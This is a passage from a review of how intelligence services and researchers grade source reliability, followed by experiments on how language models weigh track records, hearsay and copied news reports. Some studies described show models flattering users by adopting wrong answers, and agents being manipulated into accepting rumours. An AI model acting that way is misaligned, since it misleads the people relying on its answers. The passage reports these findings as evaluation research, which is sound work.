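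The captains also assigned probabilities to the labels, on average giving a report from an A source an 86% chance of being true and one from an E source 18%. But "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" each meant 40% to one captain and 80% to another. They agreed much more on order. When they assigned probabilities to all 25 combinations of A to E with 1 to 5, the average rank correlation between two captains was 0.89. A reader can therefore use the code to tell which of two reports the grader trusted more, but not how much either should change a forecast.

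When the captains saw both ratings, credibility influenced their estimates more than reliability did. On average, they gave a 38% chance of an attack when the report was rated A5, and about 75% when it was rated E1. One step down in credibility lowered their estimates about as much as two steps down in reliability. In another task, they saw two conflicting reports about which of two camps the enemy would attack, one rated higher for reliability and the other for credibility. They chose the report with the higher credibility rating 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

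This makes sense if the credibility grade already reflects the source, as most captains seem to have assumed, but it is a mistake if the grader followed the manual and left the source out.

More recent evidence suggests that the weight people give each rating depends on what they are asked to judge. Kelly and colleagues showed combinations of ratings, with no report attached, to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be, and how likely they would be to use it. The analysts rated E1 slightly more accurate than A5, but showed no significant preference on accuracy between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. They rated information from the more reliable source as more trustworthy in all three comparisons. The public gave broadly similar answers, so professional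 experience seems to have made little difference, though only 62% of the analysts already knew the scales.

People are not fully consistent with themselves either. Kelly and colleagues found that about a third of the captains' choices between reports did not clearly match the probabilities they gave the same ratings in another task. It is unclear whether conflicting ratings, such as A5, make readers less consistent. Mandel and colleagues (2023) found that analysts' judgments were less repeatable when the two ratings conflicted. Kelly and colleagues used a different measure of error and found the smallest errors when the ratings conflicted moderately, in both studies' data.

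### The American directives

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, takes a different approach to finished analyses. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, directs analysts to describe the quality of their sources in words. Relevant factors include a source's access to the information, motivation, expertise and possible bias, as well as the age of the information and the chance that an adversary is trying to deceive. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* records that the director approved the standards again in June 2023.

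The directive also separates the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. It ties probability words to numbers: "almost no chance" (1–5%), "very unlikely" (5–20%), "unlikely" (20–45%), "roughly even chance" (45–55%), "likely" (55–80%), "very likely" (80–95%) and "almost certain" (95–99%). Confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and has no numerical scale. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two.

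The distinction between probability and confidence matters when new evidence arrives. Two analysts may both call an attack "likely", one because of intercepted orders and photographs, the other because of a single untested informant. A new report should usually change the second analyst's forecast more. Kelly and colleagues object to advice that analysts should judge probability and confidence independently, since a forecast of 99% leaves almost no room for low confidence. They are right about the extremes, but confidence can vary much more near 50%, because a forecaster may give that number either for a coin toss or for an event with hardly any evidence.

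Under ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, citations should point to the most original source that presents the information in usable form. ODNI also strongly encourages a "source summary statement", which briefly describes the sources' overall strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most to the main judgments, and which ones meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. In the freighter case, an analyst who followed this guidance would trace the newspaper story back to the dockworker and tell readers that the story added no corroboration.

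A supplementary standard covers publicly and commercially available information. Its current version dates from December 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Pangea Research says the standard includes how analysts should cite social media posts, document their use of AI tools, and handle information that a commercial provider has collected and repackaged.

### Proposed repairs

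Samet proposed replacing the two ratings with one number, the probability that the report is true given everything known, including the source's record. The service would still keep a track record for each source, perhaps a separate one for each kind of information, and update it as evidence arrived. Brown and Shuford (1973), in *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence*, had already argued that numbers are shorter and more precise than verbal labels and can be scored afterwards. Without scoring, a service cannot learn whether its "usually reliable" sources are right 60% or 90% of the time.

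Samet expected "formidable problems" in getting graders to give calibrated numbers. Of the 37 captains, 21 favoured a single scale. Only 11 wanted numbers alone, and 18 preferred numbers together with words.

A single number also leaves out the reasons behind it. If an analyst receives two reports from the dockworker, each marked "73%" with no source given, they may take the second as confirmation of the first. A report's probability is most useful when the report's source is given with it.

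Numerical track records include only the reports that somebody could check, which may be the easier ones. A good record on routine ship movements also does not carry over to rare events such as preparations for war.

Other proposals still use words for the grades but change the categories or the graders. Icard's scheme classifies information by both the honesty of the source (honest, imprecise or dishonest) and the truth of the content (true, indeterminate or false). It separates lying from error, which call for different responses, but an intelligence service often cannot tell them apart. Kelly and colleagues suggest testing such schemes against the existing code. They also mention a proposal by Mandel and Irwin to have many people grade the same information and combine their answers. This would even out differences in how individuals interpret the labels, but would not correct an oversight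 that all the graders share.

### Grading an item or a body of studies

An Admiralty grade applies to one item from one source and depends on the source's record and the item's agreement with other information. GRADE rates a body of studies, mainly by their methods. A source summary statement falls between the two because it covers a whole set of sources but has no fixed procedure for turning their weaknesses into a rating.

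The Admiralty Code suits breaking news better than GRADE does. A dockworker's account, an anonymous post and a wire-service dispatch have no control groups or confidence intervals, so most of GRADE's criteria don't help distinguish them. A reader can often find out within hours whether the source has been right before, whether it was in a position to know, and whether anyone else has independently reported the same thing. The code's letters still need careful interpretation, since a new eyewitness gets an F but may be the best source available.

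GRADE is better for research findings, because the methods are usually open to inspection and the authors' record is a poor substitute for reading the methods. The code's emphasis on confirmation can also mislead. A grader using the code could reasonably have called the leg-swelling result from the six stockings trials "confirmed by other sources", but GRADE reviewers rated that evidence Low, partly because the trials may share a bias.

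Many news stories report research or official statistics, and these need both kinds of check. To check the November jobs figure, a reader has to trace the reports back to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as an intelligence analyst would, and then look at the survey's sample and margin of error, as a Cochrane reviewer would.

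## Experiments on which features of a source change a model's answer

An experimenter can test whether a language model responds to the features human graders look for, such as a source's track record, by giving it the same evidence twice with one feature changed and checking whether its answer changes.

An early experiment of this kind, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), paired controversial questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages that argued for "yes" or "no". The models' answers depended most on how relevant a page was to the question. Scientific references and a neutral tone made little difference, although people consider both important. Neither guarantees that a page is reliable, but relevance is no guide to reliability at all. The models tested are long out of date, and researchers have since tested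 features that bear more directly on reliability.

### Type and prestige of the source

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models favour some types of source over others. They gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers measured the probability the model gave each answer, first with no sources named and then with each table credited to an invented source. The preference for a source is the difference between the two:

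preference = P(its answer, sources named) − P(its answer, no sources named)

The entities and sources were all fictional, so the models could not know the right answer or have formed an opinion of a particular newspaper in training. The researchers also showed each of the 7,440 pairs of tables in both orders, since models often favour an answer because of its position.

The 13 models ranked the sources similarly. Government agencies came first, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them also leaned towards newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had little effect. Repeating the less credible source's claim can reverse the ranking (see the next section).

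Schuster and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Lu and Zhang's, in which the publisher's name hardly affected a small model's forecasts, but the experiments had different designs. Lu and Zhang changed the publisher's name on fabricated articles. Schuster and colleagues gave the model two sources that contradicted each other and nothing else to go on. A model may use the type of source only to break such a tie.

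Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' preference was in the same direction as in their choices between tables, but stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction. A model's answers about which sources are credible therefore only imperfectly predict how it will use them.

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) measured how well five small open models could judge the authority of websites, using PageRank as the standard. PageRank scores a site by the links it receives and gives more weight to links from high-scoring sites. It measures prestige, not the quality of a site's evidence. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a respected academic blog can score lower than a mainstream news aggregator, even on the blog's own subject.

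The largest model, Qwen3-32B, ranked sites using only their domain names, and its rankings had a correlation of up to 0.75 with PageRank. Adding text from the web pages usually made the rankings worse. When the models scored a list of sites together, adding text lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.63 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.66 to 0.27 for Llama 3 8B. The researchers suspect that long passages draw the model's attention to surface features such as fluency. However, text helped with pairs of sites that had nearly the same PageRank, raising Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 36% to 75% when the model scored both sites.

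A model can agree less with PageRank without judging sources any worse. If an obscure site sources its claims carefully, a reader should think better of it, but scoring against PageRank would count that as an error.

The same paper's filtering test is more informative because it measures whether the final answers are right. The researchers wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on topics such as medicine and current affairs, and collected ten web pages for each, choosing a mix of sites with high and low PageRank. A model then scored the pages by relevance, by usefulness for answering the question, or by authority, and only the top one, three or five were used for the final answer. When scoring authority, the model saw only the pages' web addresses.

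Filtering pages by authority gave the most accurate answers for all five models, regardless of how many pages were kept. With three pages, Qwen3-14B answered 75% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% after filtering by usefulness, 58% with no filter and 45% after filtering by relevance. For four of the five models, filtering by relevance was worse than not filtering. This is a concern for AI forecasters built with the pipeline described earlier, which filters only by relevance.

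The filter used the models' own estimates of authority, so its success does not depend on PageRank being the right standard. But the researchers chose subjects on which low-authority sites often mislead, which favours such a filter. With only 120 questions, each accuracy figure also has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points. The filter also gives every page on a site the same grade, whatever the claim, which GRADE avoids.

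Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, took 3,180 claims that professional fact-checkers had judged true or false. They turned each claim into a question, collected the top ten Google results, and had GPT-4 label each page as supporting or refuting the claim. The pages disagreed on 611 claims, which make up the CONFACT dataset. One was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over comments by President Macron. An Iranian news agency reported it as true, while the BBC reported that Pogba was taking legal action over the "fake" story.

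A system that takes a majority vote of such pages fails whenever the misleading ones outnumber the rest. Ge and colleagues therefore tried giving systems information about each publisher. They removed pages from publishers with low credibility, added a credibility score to the relevance score when ranking passages, or put a description of the publisher next to each passage that the model read. They found that using this information well significantly improved the models' verdicts. Accuracy on CONFACT can be misleading, however, because the right answer is "no" for 486 of the 611 claims, so a system that always said "no" would score 80%.

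The human results in the same study are a reason for caution about using ordinary readers as the standard. Annotators rated the publishers' credibility, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. The annotators gave trustworthy ratings to about 70% of the misleading sources that the website flagged as unreliable.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) examines separately whether models can judge a source's reliability and whether they apply that judgment when answering. When models scored sources directly, their scores had a correlation of 0.41 with independent reliability ratings, so they had a fair idea of which sources were better. But how far they changed their answers in response to a source had a correlation of only 0.03 with its reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models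 were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at giving reliable sources more weight.

### Swapping two sources' track records

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, provide the clearest test of this gap. They wrote 500 fictional cases in which observers report on some fact, and gave them to 13 models. In one case, one observer reports that a reference binder is in the upper cabinet, and another reports that it is in the lower one. The case also gives each observer's record on eight earlier reports that were later checked. One observer was right seven times and the other four times.

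The researchers then swap the two records and leave everything else unchanged, so that the better record now belongs to the observer who says "lower". They measure the effect as

shift = P(model chooses "lower" | better record says "lower") − P(model chooses "lower" | better record says "upper")

P is the share of cases in which the model makes that choice. The shift is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the better record and 0 for one that ignores the records. In a separate request, the researchers ask which observer had the higher proportion of correct reports. The model does not see its answer to one question when it answers the other.

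The table shows results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled cases. The last two columns come from similar comparisons, in which the researchers changed either the time of the reported event or the order of the paragraphs.

| Model | Identifies the better record | Shift from swapping records | Shift from time of event | Shift from text order (size only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
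| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 44 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 1 | 52 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 68 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 | 25 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 58 | 6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 87 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

All seven models could almost always tell which observer had been more reliable. Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice as a result, while GPT-6 Sol always did. Qwen3.5-27B's shift was still under 1 point when the researchers counted only the cases in which it had identified the better record in both versions, so occasional misreadings of the records do not explain the small shifts. Both Qwen models in the table also understood the cases, since they answered correctly every time when the researchers added a trusted check that settled where the binder was.

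Qwen3.5-27B was much more sensitive to the order of the paragraphs, which should not matter. Reversing the order changed its choice in a net 44% of cases, generally in favour of whatever came last.

The swap test only requires knowing which observer did better, so coarse knowledge of their records would have been enough. Qwen3.5-27B could state both observers' exact scores only 54.5% of the time, and when their records were equally good, it never said so.

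A shift of 0 has less damaging explanations. The researchers ran the Qwen models without their "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering, and ran the commercial models on their providers' settings. Part of the difference between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol may therefore reflect whether the model reasoned before answering. The Qwen models also always gave their most probable answer, so a swap that lowered that answer's probability from 90% to 60% would not have changed the response.

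Each case also includes a trusted record of the earlier state, such as where the binder was at 10:00, and a model might reasonably assume that nobody had moved it. That could justify a small shift, but it hardly justifies a shift of exactly 0 across all 500 cases. In a follow-up with 300 cases, Zhang and colleagues stated both observers' exact scores in the prompt. The shift rose to about 22 points in Qwen3.5-27B and stayed at 0 in Qwen3.8-27B.

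The quality of the current evidence had little effect on any model. The largest shift was 15 points, and in GPT-6 Sol it was 5. The photograph in the better version showed the binder's whole identifying tag, while the one in the worse version showed only the first part, so it might have been of a different binder. This problem resembles indirectness in GRADE.

### Prompts that make the record count

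Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a different prompt could close the gap. With three Qwen models, they tried four additions just before the final question: irrelevant text as a control, a paragraph restating the facts about the sources, a ledger listing the same facts source by source, and the ledger followed by a general rule.

Under the rule, the model was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the current evidence, whether the reports were independent and when the events happened. It was not to treat repeated reports with the same origin as independent confirmation, or to base its answer on text order alone. The rule contained no hints about the answer to any particular case.

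| Addition to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in a paragraph | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Same facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Each figure is the shift, in percentage points, when the two sources' records are swapped. In the two larger models, restating the facts helped, even though the models had already read them. Organising the facts as a ledger added little or nothing. The rule added the most, 39 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 47 in Qwen3.6-27B. These models could evidently use a source's record but did so only when prompted.

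None of this worked on the smallest model, whose shift never reached 1 point. The rule did make it more sensitive to whether two reports had separate evidence roots. All four additions, including the irrelevant text, also made it more sensitive to the order of the paragraphs. In the two larger models, the irrelevant text alone cut the influence of text order by more than half, so the improvement can't all be credited to the facts.

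The rule may simply tell the model what the experimenters want, since historical reliability is the first item on its list and a model trained to follow instructions will act on it. That may be good enough for someone building a research agent, who needs the model to comply. But the rule doesn't specify how much each consideration should count. When the rule was added to the ledger, the shift caused by the time of the event fell from 82 to 71 points for Qwen3.5-27B, and it isn't known whether that change was an improvement.

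The remedy also requires facts about the source to restate. If an article's summary omits the source, as can happen in the usual forecasting pipeline, the model can't apply a rule about source reliability. A later section covers a different approach, changing the models themselves.

### Stated accuracy rates

Some experimenters tell the model how accurate a source is. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a source endorses a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and the prompt gives the source's accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%. Google's Gemma followed the source's wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the stated accuracy was 20%, 8.8% when it was 50% and 58.6% when it was 90%. Claude's rates were 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3%. GPT-5.4's rate stayed between 7% and 10%.

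It is tempting to call Gemma gullible and GPT-5.4 robust, or Gemma responsive and GPT-5.4 stubborn. Bayes' rule shows why neither label follows from these numbers. Suppose a question has ten options, a source is right 90% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong options. If the source endorses a particular option, that endorsement is 81 times as probable if the option is right as it is if the model's own answer is right (0.9 against 0.1/9). Suppose also that the model spreads its own doubt evenly over the other nine options, and that it is correct with probability c by its own estimate. The odds that the source is right and the model wrong are then

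81 × ((1 − c)/9) / c = 9(1 − c)/c

If a source that is 90% accurate contradicts a model that is 90% sure of its answer, the model should be undecided. A model that is 99% sure should keep its answer, at odds of 11 to 1, and one that is 50% sure should switch, at odds of 9 to 1. Whether a model should defer to the source therefore depends on what the model already knows. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* makes the same point in general terms and describes its results as responsiveness to a stated number, not as evidence of good or bad trust.

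Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a similar test on four newer models: two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took questions a model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. They also followed experts and textbooks more often than the user's unsupported opinion.

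The result of a lookup tool was especially persuasive, but most models shifted their answers nearly as much when the user merely said that a tool had returned that result. An intelligence officer would treat the two as different evidence, because the user's report could be wrong or invented.

Another comparison shows that judging models only by how often they adopt a user's unsupported suggestion can mislead. In half of the questions, the model was initially right and the suggestion wrong, and in the other half the reverse. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source, a difference of 6 points. Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time, a difference of 20 points. Opus 5 resisted unsupported claims largely because it resisted claims in general.

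Attempts to make models defer less to users can also make them less willing to accept claims from credible sources. Shapira and colleagues found this effect with system prompts that warned against deferring to the user. In two small open models, they also identified 1,000 weights (out of billions) that supported deference to users and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users, but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

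### Recency, forecasts and hearsay

Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave seven small open models a series of numerical readings of some risk and a written summary that contradicted it. The models had to predict whether the next value would be high or low. In one version, the two sources covered different periods and the newer one was always right. In another, they covered the same period, but one was marked as unreliable and the other was right. Most models were considerably better at following the newer source in the first version than the reliable source in the second.

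This may partly reflect how the researchers signalled unreliability. For the numerical readings, they deleted half of the 16 values. The remaining eight can still show a clear trend, so a model that trusted them was not obviously making a mistake. Zhang and colleagues, who compared recency and reliability in a different way, also found that the time of the event had a larger effect than the sources' records in eight of the twelve models for which they could measure both. The exceptions were GPT-6 Sol, Kimi-K2.6, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7.

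Carletti and colleagues saw the worst errors when the prompt included a prediction from an external forecasting tool. The prediction was always wrong, and the prompt described the tool as using the same observations the model had. The Qwen and Gemma models still followed it so often that their accuracy sometimes fell almost to zero. A reader might reasonably assume that a specialised tool had found something in the data, and the prompt didn't include the tool's track record. The result is still relevant to AI forecasters, which may read other people's forecasts alongside the news and would need each forecaster's record to weigh them.

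Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured whether models discount reports that have no named source. Each item describes a scene and asks how probable a statement about it is. The model is then given one more fact, which human annotators had labelled as making the statement more or less likely. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The prompt introduces the new fact with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

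Jhang tested 15 configurations of models and settings. In all of them, the new fact moved probabilities in the right direction, by an average of 16 to 29 points. In 13, the hearsay wording reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average movement was 25.3 points when the fact was stated directly and 5.4 points less with the hearsay wording.

In OLMo 2, a small open model, the size of the reduction depended on the direction of the evidence. When the evidence made the statement more likely, the model raised its estimate by 4.7 points for hearsay, against 14.4 for a stated fact. When the evidence made the statement less likely, the model lowered its estimate by nearly 26 points for both. The hearsay wording also increased the share of items on which the models moved in the wrong direction, from 16% to 22% in OLMo 2 and from 9% to 12% in GPT-6.1 Sol.

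An anonymous report should normally move a probability in the same direction as an established fact, but by less, unless the speaker is more likely to say it when it is false. Jhang concludes that the wording changes the direction of some updates as well as their size. Random variation could also explain some of the reversals, because noise is more likely to reverse a small movement than a large one. The annotators' labels give only a direction, so Jhang does not say whether the discount was too large or too small.

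### From sensitivity to correct weighting

Most of these experiments use invented cases, which let the experimenter change a source's record and keep everything else the same. A real government page differs from a real blog post in style, length, relevance and accuracy, and the model may have read both in training. In an invented case, any consistent change in the answer must come from the record. A shift of 0 in Qwen3.8-27B is therefore solid evidence that the model did not use the records to choose between answers under those conditions.

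The conditions are unusual, however. Real articles almost never state that their author was right in seven of the last eight cases, so a research agent would have to find or estimate the figure. The models in the swap test had to answer with a single letter and could not search for a third source or say they were unsure. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote 80 of their cases in more natural language, GPT-6 Sol still shifted by 100 points and Qwen3.8-27B by 0, while GPT-5.4's shift rose from 6 points to 16. But those cases were also invented and still stated the records in full.

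Experiments with real pages, such as those on CONFACT, avoid some of these problems and have correct answers to check against. But a model may reach the right verdict because it remembers the story, regardless of how it judges the sources.

A shift of 100 points doesn't prove that a model weighted the records correctly either. Suppose that nothing else in the case favours either cabinet and that the two observers' errors are independent. Laplace's rule, a common way to estimate accuracy from a short record, adds one success and one failure. Seven out of eight then becomes 80%, and four out of eight becomes 50%, which is no better than chance. The binder is therefore 80% likely to be where the better observer says, so swapping the records should change the probability of "lower" from 20% to 80%, a shift of 60 points.

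If the better observer had been right five times out of eight, the estimated accuracy would be 60%, and the correct shift in probability would be only 20 points. A model that always picks the better-supported answer would shift by 100 points in both cases. That policy is right for someone who has to open one cabinet, but an AI forecaster has to state a probability, and it would be badly overconfident if it treated five out of eight like seven out of eight.

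To tell these apart, an experiment would have to vary a source's record in small steps and have the model give a probability each time, so that its answers could be compared with Bayes' rule. In the experiments on stated accuracy, the record varies but the model makes a choice instead of giving a probability. Jhang asks for probabilities but gives the anonymous speaker no record.

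## Experiments on repeated and copied reports

The same claim often appears in several texts on the web, and a system has to work out whether they come from several sources or from one. Copying is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) linked 18.9% of a random sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 to a near-copy at another outlet (*Copies Are Not Confirmations*). The real share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and many copies would have fallen outside it. Most of the matches they checked were wire stories, syndicated pieces, or articles shared between newspapers with the same owner.

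Repetition can even reverse the preference for institutional sources that Schuster and colleagues found, if the less credible source's claim appears more than once.

### One report and its copies

Metales and colleagues asked four models whether claims about invented people were true, for example that someone called Ta Tasken was born in Lima. The prompt contained one or more reports of the claim, each from a different invented outlet. The models had no other information about these people, so they accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates, and almost never accepted a claim without a report.

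The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted. For the last two columns, each model was given a note stating that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 copies and note | 10 copies and note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% | 51% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% | 57% |
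| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% | 0% |

Three reporters working separately wouldn't write identical articles, so a model that counted independent sources would accept a claim about as often after three copies as after one report. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of claims after one report and 71% after three copies, with 52 of the 80 answers changing from "false" to "true" and none changing the other way. An editor's decision to reprint a story may be slight evidence for it, but that hardly justifies so large a rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's smaller rise could be chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had little room to rise because it already accepted nearly every claim after one report.

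The effect persisted when phi4 could answer "unsure" as well as "true" or "false". It accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies.

The models responded to different features of the copies. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims, so it seems to have relied on the number of outlets. Phi4 accepted 62%, which is between its rates for one report and for copies from three outlets, so both repetition and the number of outlets mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sensitive to wording and accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. Sensitivity to wording is a weak safeguard, since anyone with a language model can reword an article.

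Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted claims less often when given ten copies of a report than when given three. Phi4 still accepted 93% of the claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports, so the longer prompt does not explain its drop. It also accepted fewer claims (55%) when the three copies carried the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rival organisations may look suspicious.

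All four models are old, so the rates say little about current ones.

### Telling a model that reports share a source

The note about the wire story made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4, but it had a large effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the model had counted the three reprints as one source, it should have accepted about 64% of the claims, as it did after a single report. Instead it accepted none, and it also rejected the true claims about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources. The forced choice explains part of this result, because when "unsure" was available, the model chose it for every claim that came with the note. Even with that option, however, it accepted 11% of the claims after one report without a note.

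With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a table that listed each report's outlet and original source, with no instruction about how to use it, worked about as well as the note. The table worked better than the note with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepted 49% of the claims when given the table and 79% when given the note.

Newer models also differ in how they respond to shared sources. Zhang and colleagues invented cases in which the reports came either from one observation or from separate ones. This difference shifted the choices of GPT-5.4 by 70 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7 by 55, Kimi-K2.6 by 27 and Grok 4.3 by 18. GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by less than 1 point. The cases also varied the observers' track records, and GPT-6 Sol always followed the observer with the better one. It may not have taken the shared observation into account, or the track records may have been enough to determine its choice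 either way. Track records hardly affected GPT-5.4's choices.

Some AI forecasters now have instructions to look for shared sources. The agent in *AlphaBet* (2026) keeps a notebook of evidence because it does not carry its reasoning from one step to the next. Under its instructions, it should record, for instance, that three articles cite the same press release. These notes preserve information that the usual 100-word summaries can lose, but the agent still has to use them when it sets a probability.

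Adding more agents to check the evidence does not remove the problem if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups of agents that shared a news feed accepted rumours more than half the time, both when they decided by majority vote and when a judge model with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

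### What partly independent reports are worth

Exact copies of a report should count once, but many reports share a source and still add some information. Shao and colleagues built artificial cases with reports of this second kind, for which they could calculate the correct probability exactly.

Each case has a hidden fact that is either "yes" or "no", with a stated prior probability of 25%, 50% or 75% for "yes". Two independent sources each form a view of it, which is right with probability a. Each source then issues three reports. A report normally repeats the source's view, but with probability e it states the opposite. The probability that a report is right is therefore

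r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The researchers kept r at 0.65 and varied a and e. When a = 1 and e = 0.35, the source always knows the truth and the three reports err independently. When a = 0.65 and e = 0, the reports are copies, so all three are right or wrong together. Two settings in between give correlations of 0.3 and 0.6 between the errors of reports from the same source.

Suppose all three reports from one source say "yes". The likelihood ratio is

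[a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³] / [(1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³]

When one source's reports all say "yes", their likelihood ratio is 6.4 if they are independent, 2.9 at a correlation of 0.3, 2.2 at 0.6, and 1.9 if they are copies, the same as for a single report. If the other source's reports also all say "yes", the two ratios multiply, and the second column of the table gives the correct probability, starting from a prior of 50%. Whatever the correlation, someone who counts all six reports in full will answer 98%, and someone who counts each source once will answer 78%.

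| Correlation between a source's reports | Correct probability after six "yes" reports | Average penalty for counting every report | Average penalty for counting each source once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 98% | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 89% | 0.009 | 0.024 |
| 0.6 | 83% | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| 1 (copies) | 78% | 0.030 | 0 |

Each penalty is the amount a rule adds to the expected Brier score, averaged over all possible combinations of reports. Counting each source once is right only in the row for copies. At a correlation of 0.3, it is worse than ignoring the correlation.

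Some of this penalty arises because this version of the rule keeps only a source's earliest report. If a source issues two "yes" reports and one "no", the "no" cancels one "yes", so the three together are worth one "yes". But the "no" comes first a third of the time, and the rule then keeps only that report. Taking the majority of each source's reports avoids this mistake and reduces the penalty for independent reports from 0.045 to 0.019. The rest arises because the rule gives three agreeing reports the weight of one.

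### What the count-once instruction did to four models

Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 such cases to four commercial models, with and without an instruction to use each source's earliest report and ignore the others. The prompt included everything needed to calculate the exact answer: the prior, how the reports arose, the values of a and e, the correlation, and which reports shared a source.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so without the instruction. Claude's probabilities were within 0.001 of the correct one in all but two cases, and GPT's in all but one. With the instruction, both models gave probabilities within 0.001 of what it implied in every case, including those where it was wrong. When the reports were independent, following the instruction raised the models' expected Brier score by 0.044, about a third of the 0.133 that even the best possible forecaster would score, because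 they discarded four of the six reports they had been weighing correctly.

The next table shows how the instruction changed each model's expected Brier score. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Model | Answers without the instruction | Change with independent reports | Change with copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Almost always exact | +0.044 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Almost always exact | +0.044 | 0 |
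| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Too much weight on agreeing reports | +0.030 | −0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Often just the prior | −0.014 | −0.003 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies of a report the weight of 2.9 independent reports, when they should have counted as one. A count-once instruction almost completely fixed this error, but it made the model worse both when the reports were independent and when their correlation was 0.3.

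GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake, giving the reports too little weight. Without the instruction, it repeated the prior in more than half of its answers, as if the six reports contained no information. At correlations of 0.3 and 0.6, it gave three agreeing reports less weight than one report deserves. The instruction improved its answers on independent reports, although the model gave the answer the rule called for in only 1 of the 415 cases where that answer differed from the prior. The instruction apparently helped by getting the model to take some account of the reports. The small improvement with copied reports could be due to chance.

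How closely a model follows a rule is a bad measure of whether the rule helps. When the reports were independent, the two models that followed the rule perfectly lost the most, and the one that followed it least was the only one to gain.

The researchers did not run the models on equal terms. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol could reason before answering, at a low setting, while Claude Haiku 5.5 had its thinking mode off and GPT-6 Luna had no reasoning. Some of the difference may disappear if the smaller models are allowed to reason.

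Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, which said that copies add nothing new, that other reports from the same source may add something, and that the model should avoid both over-counting and under-counting. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models at any level of correlation. But it helped less with copies, where help was most needed, improving Claude Haiku 5.5's score by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the count-once instruction.

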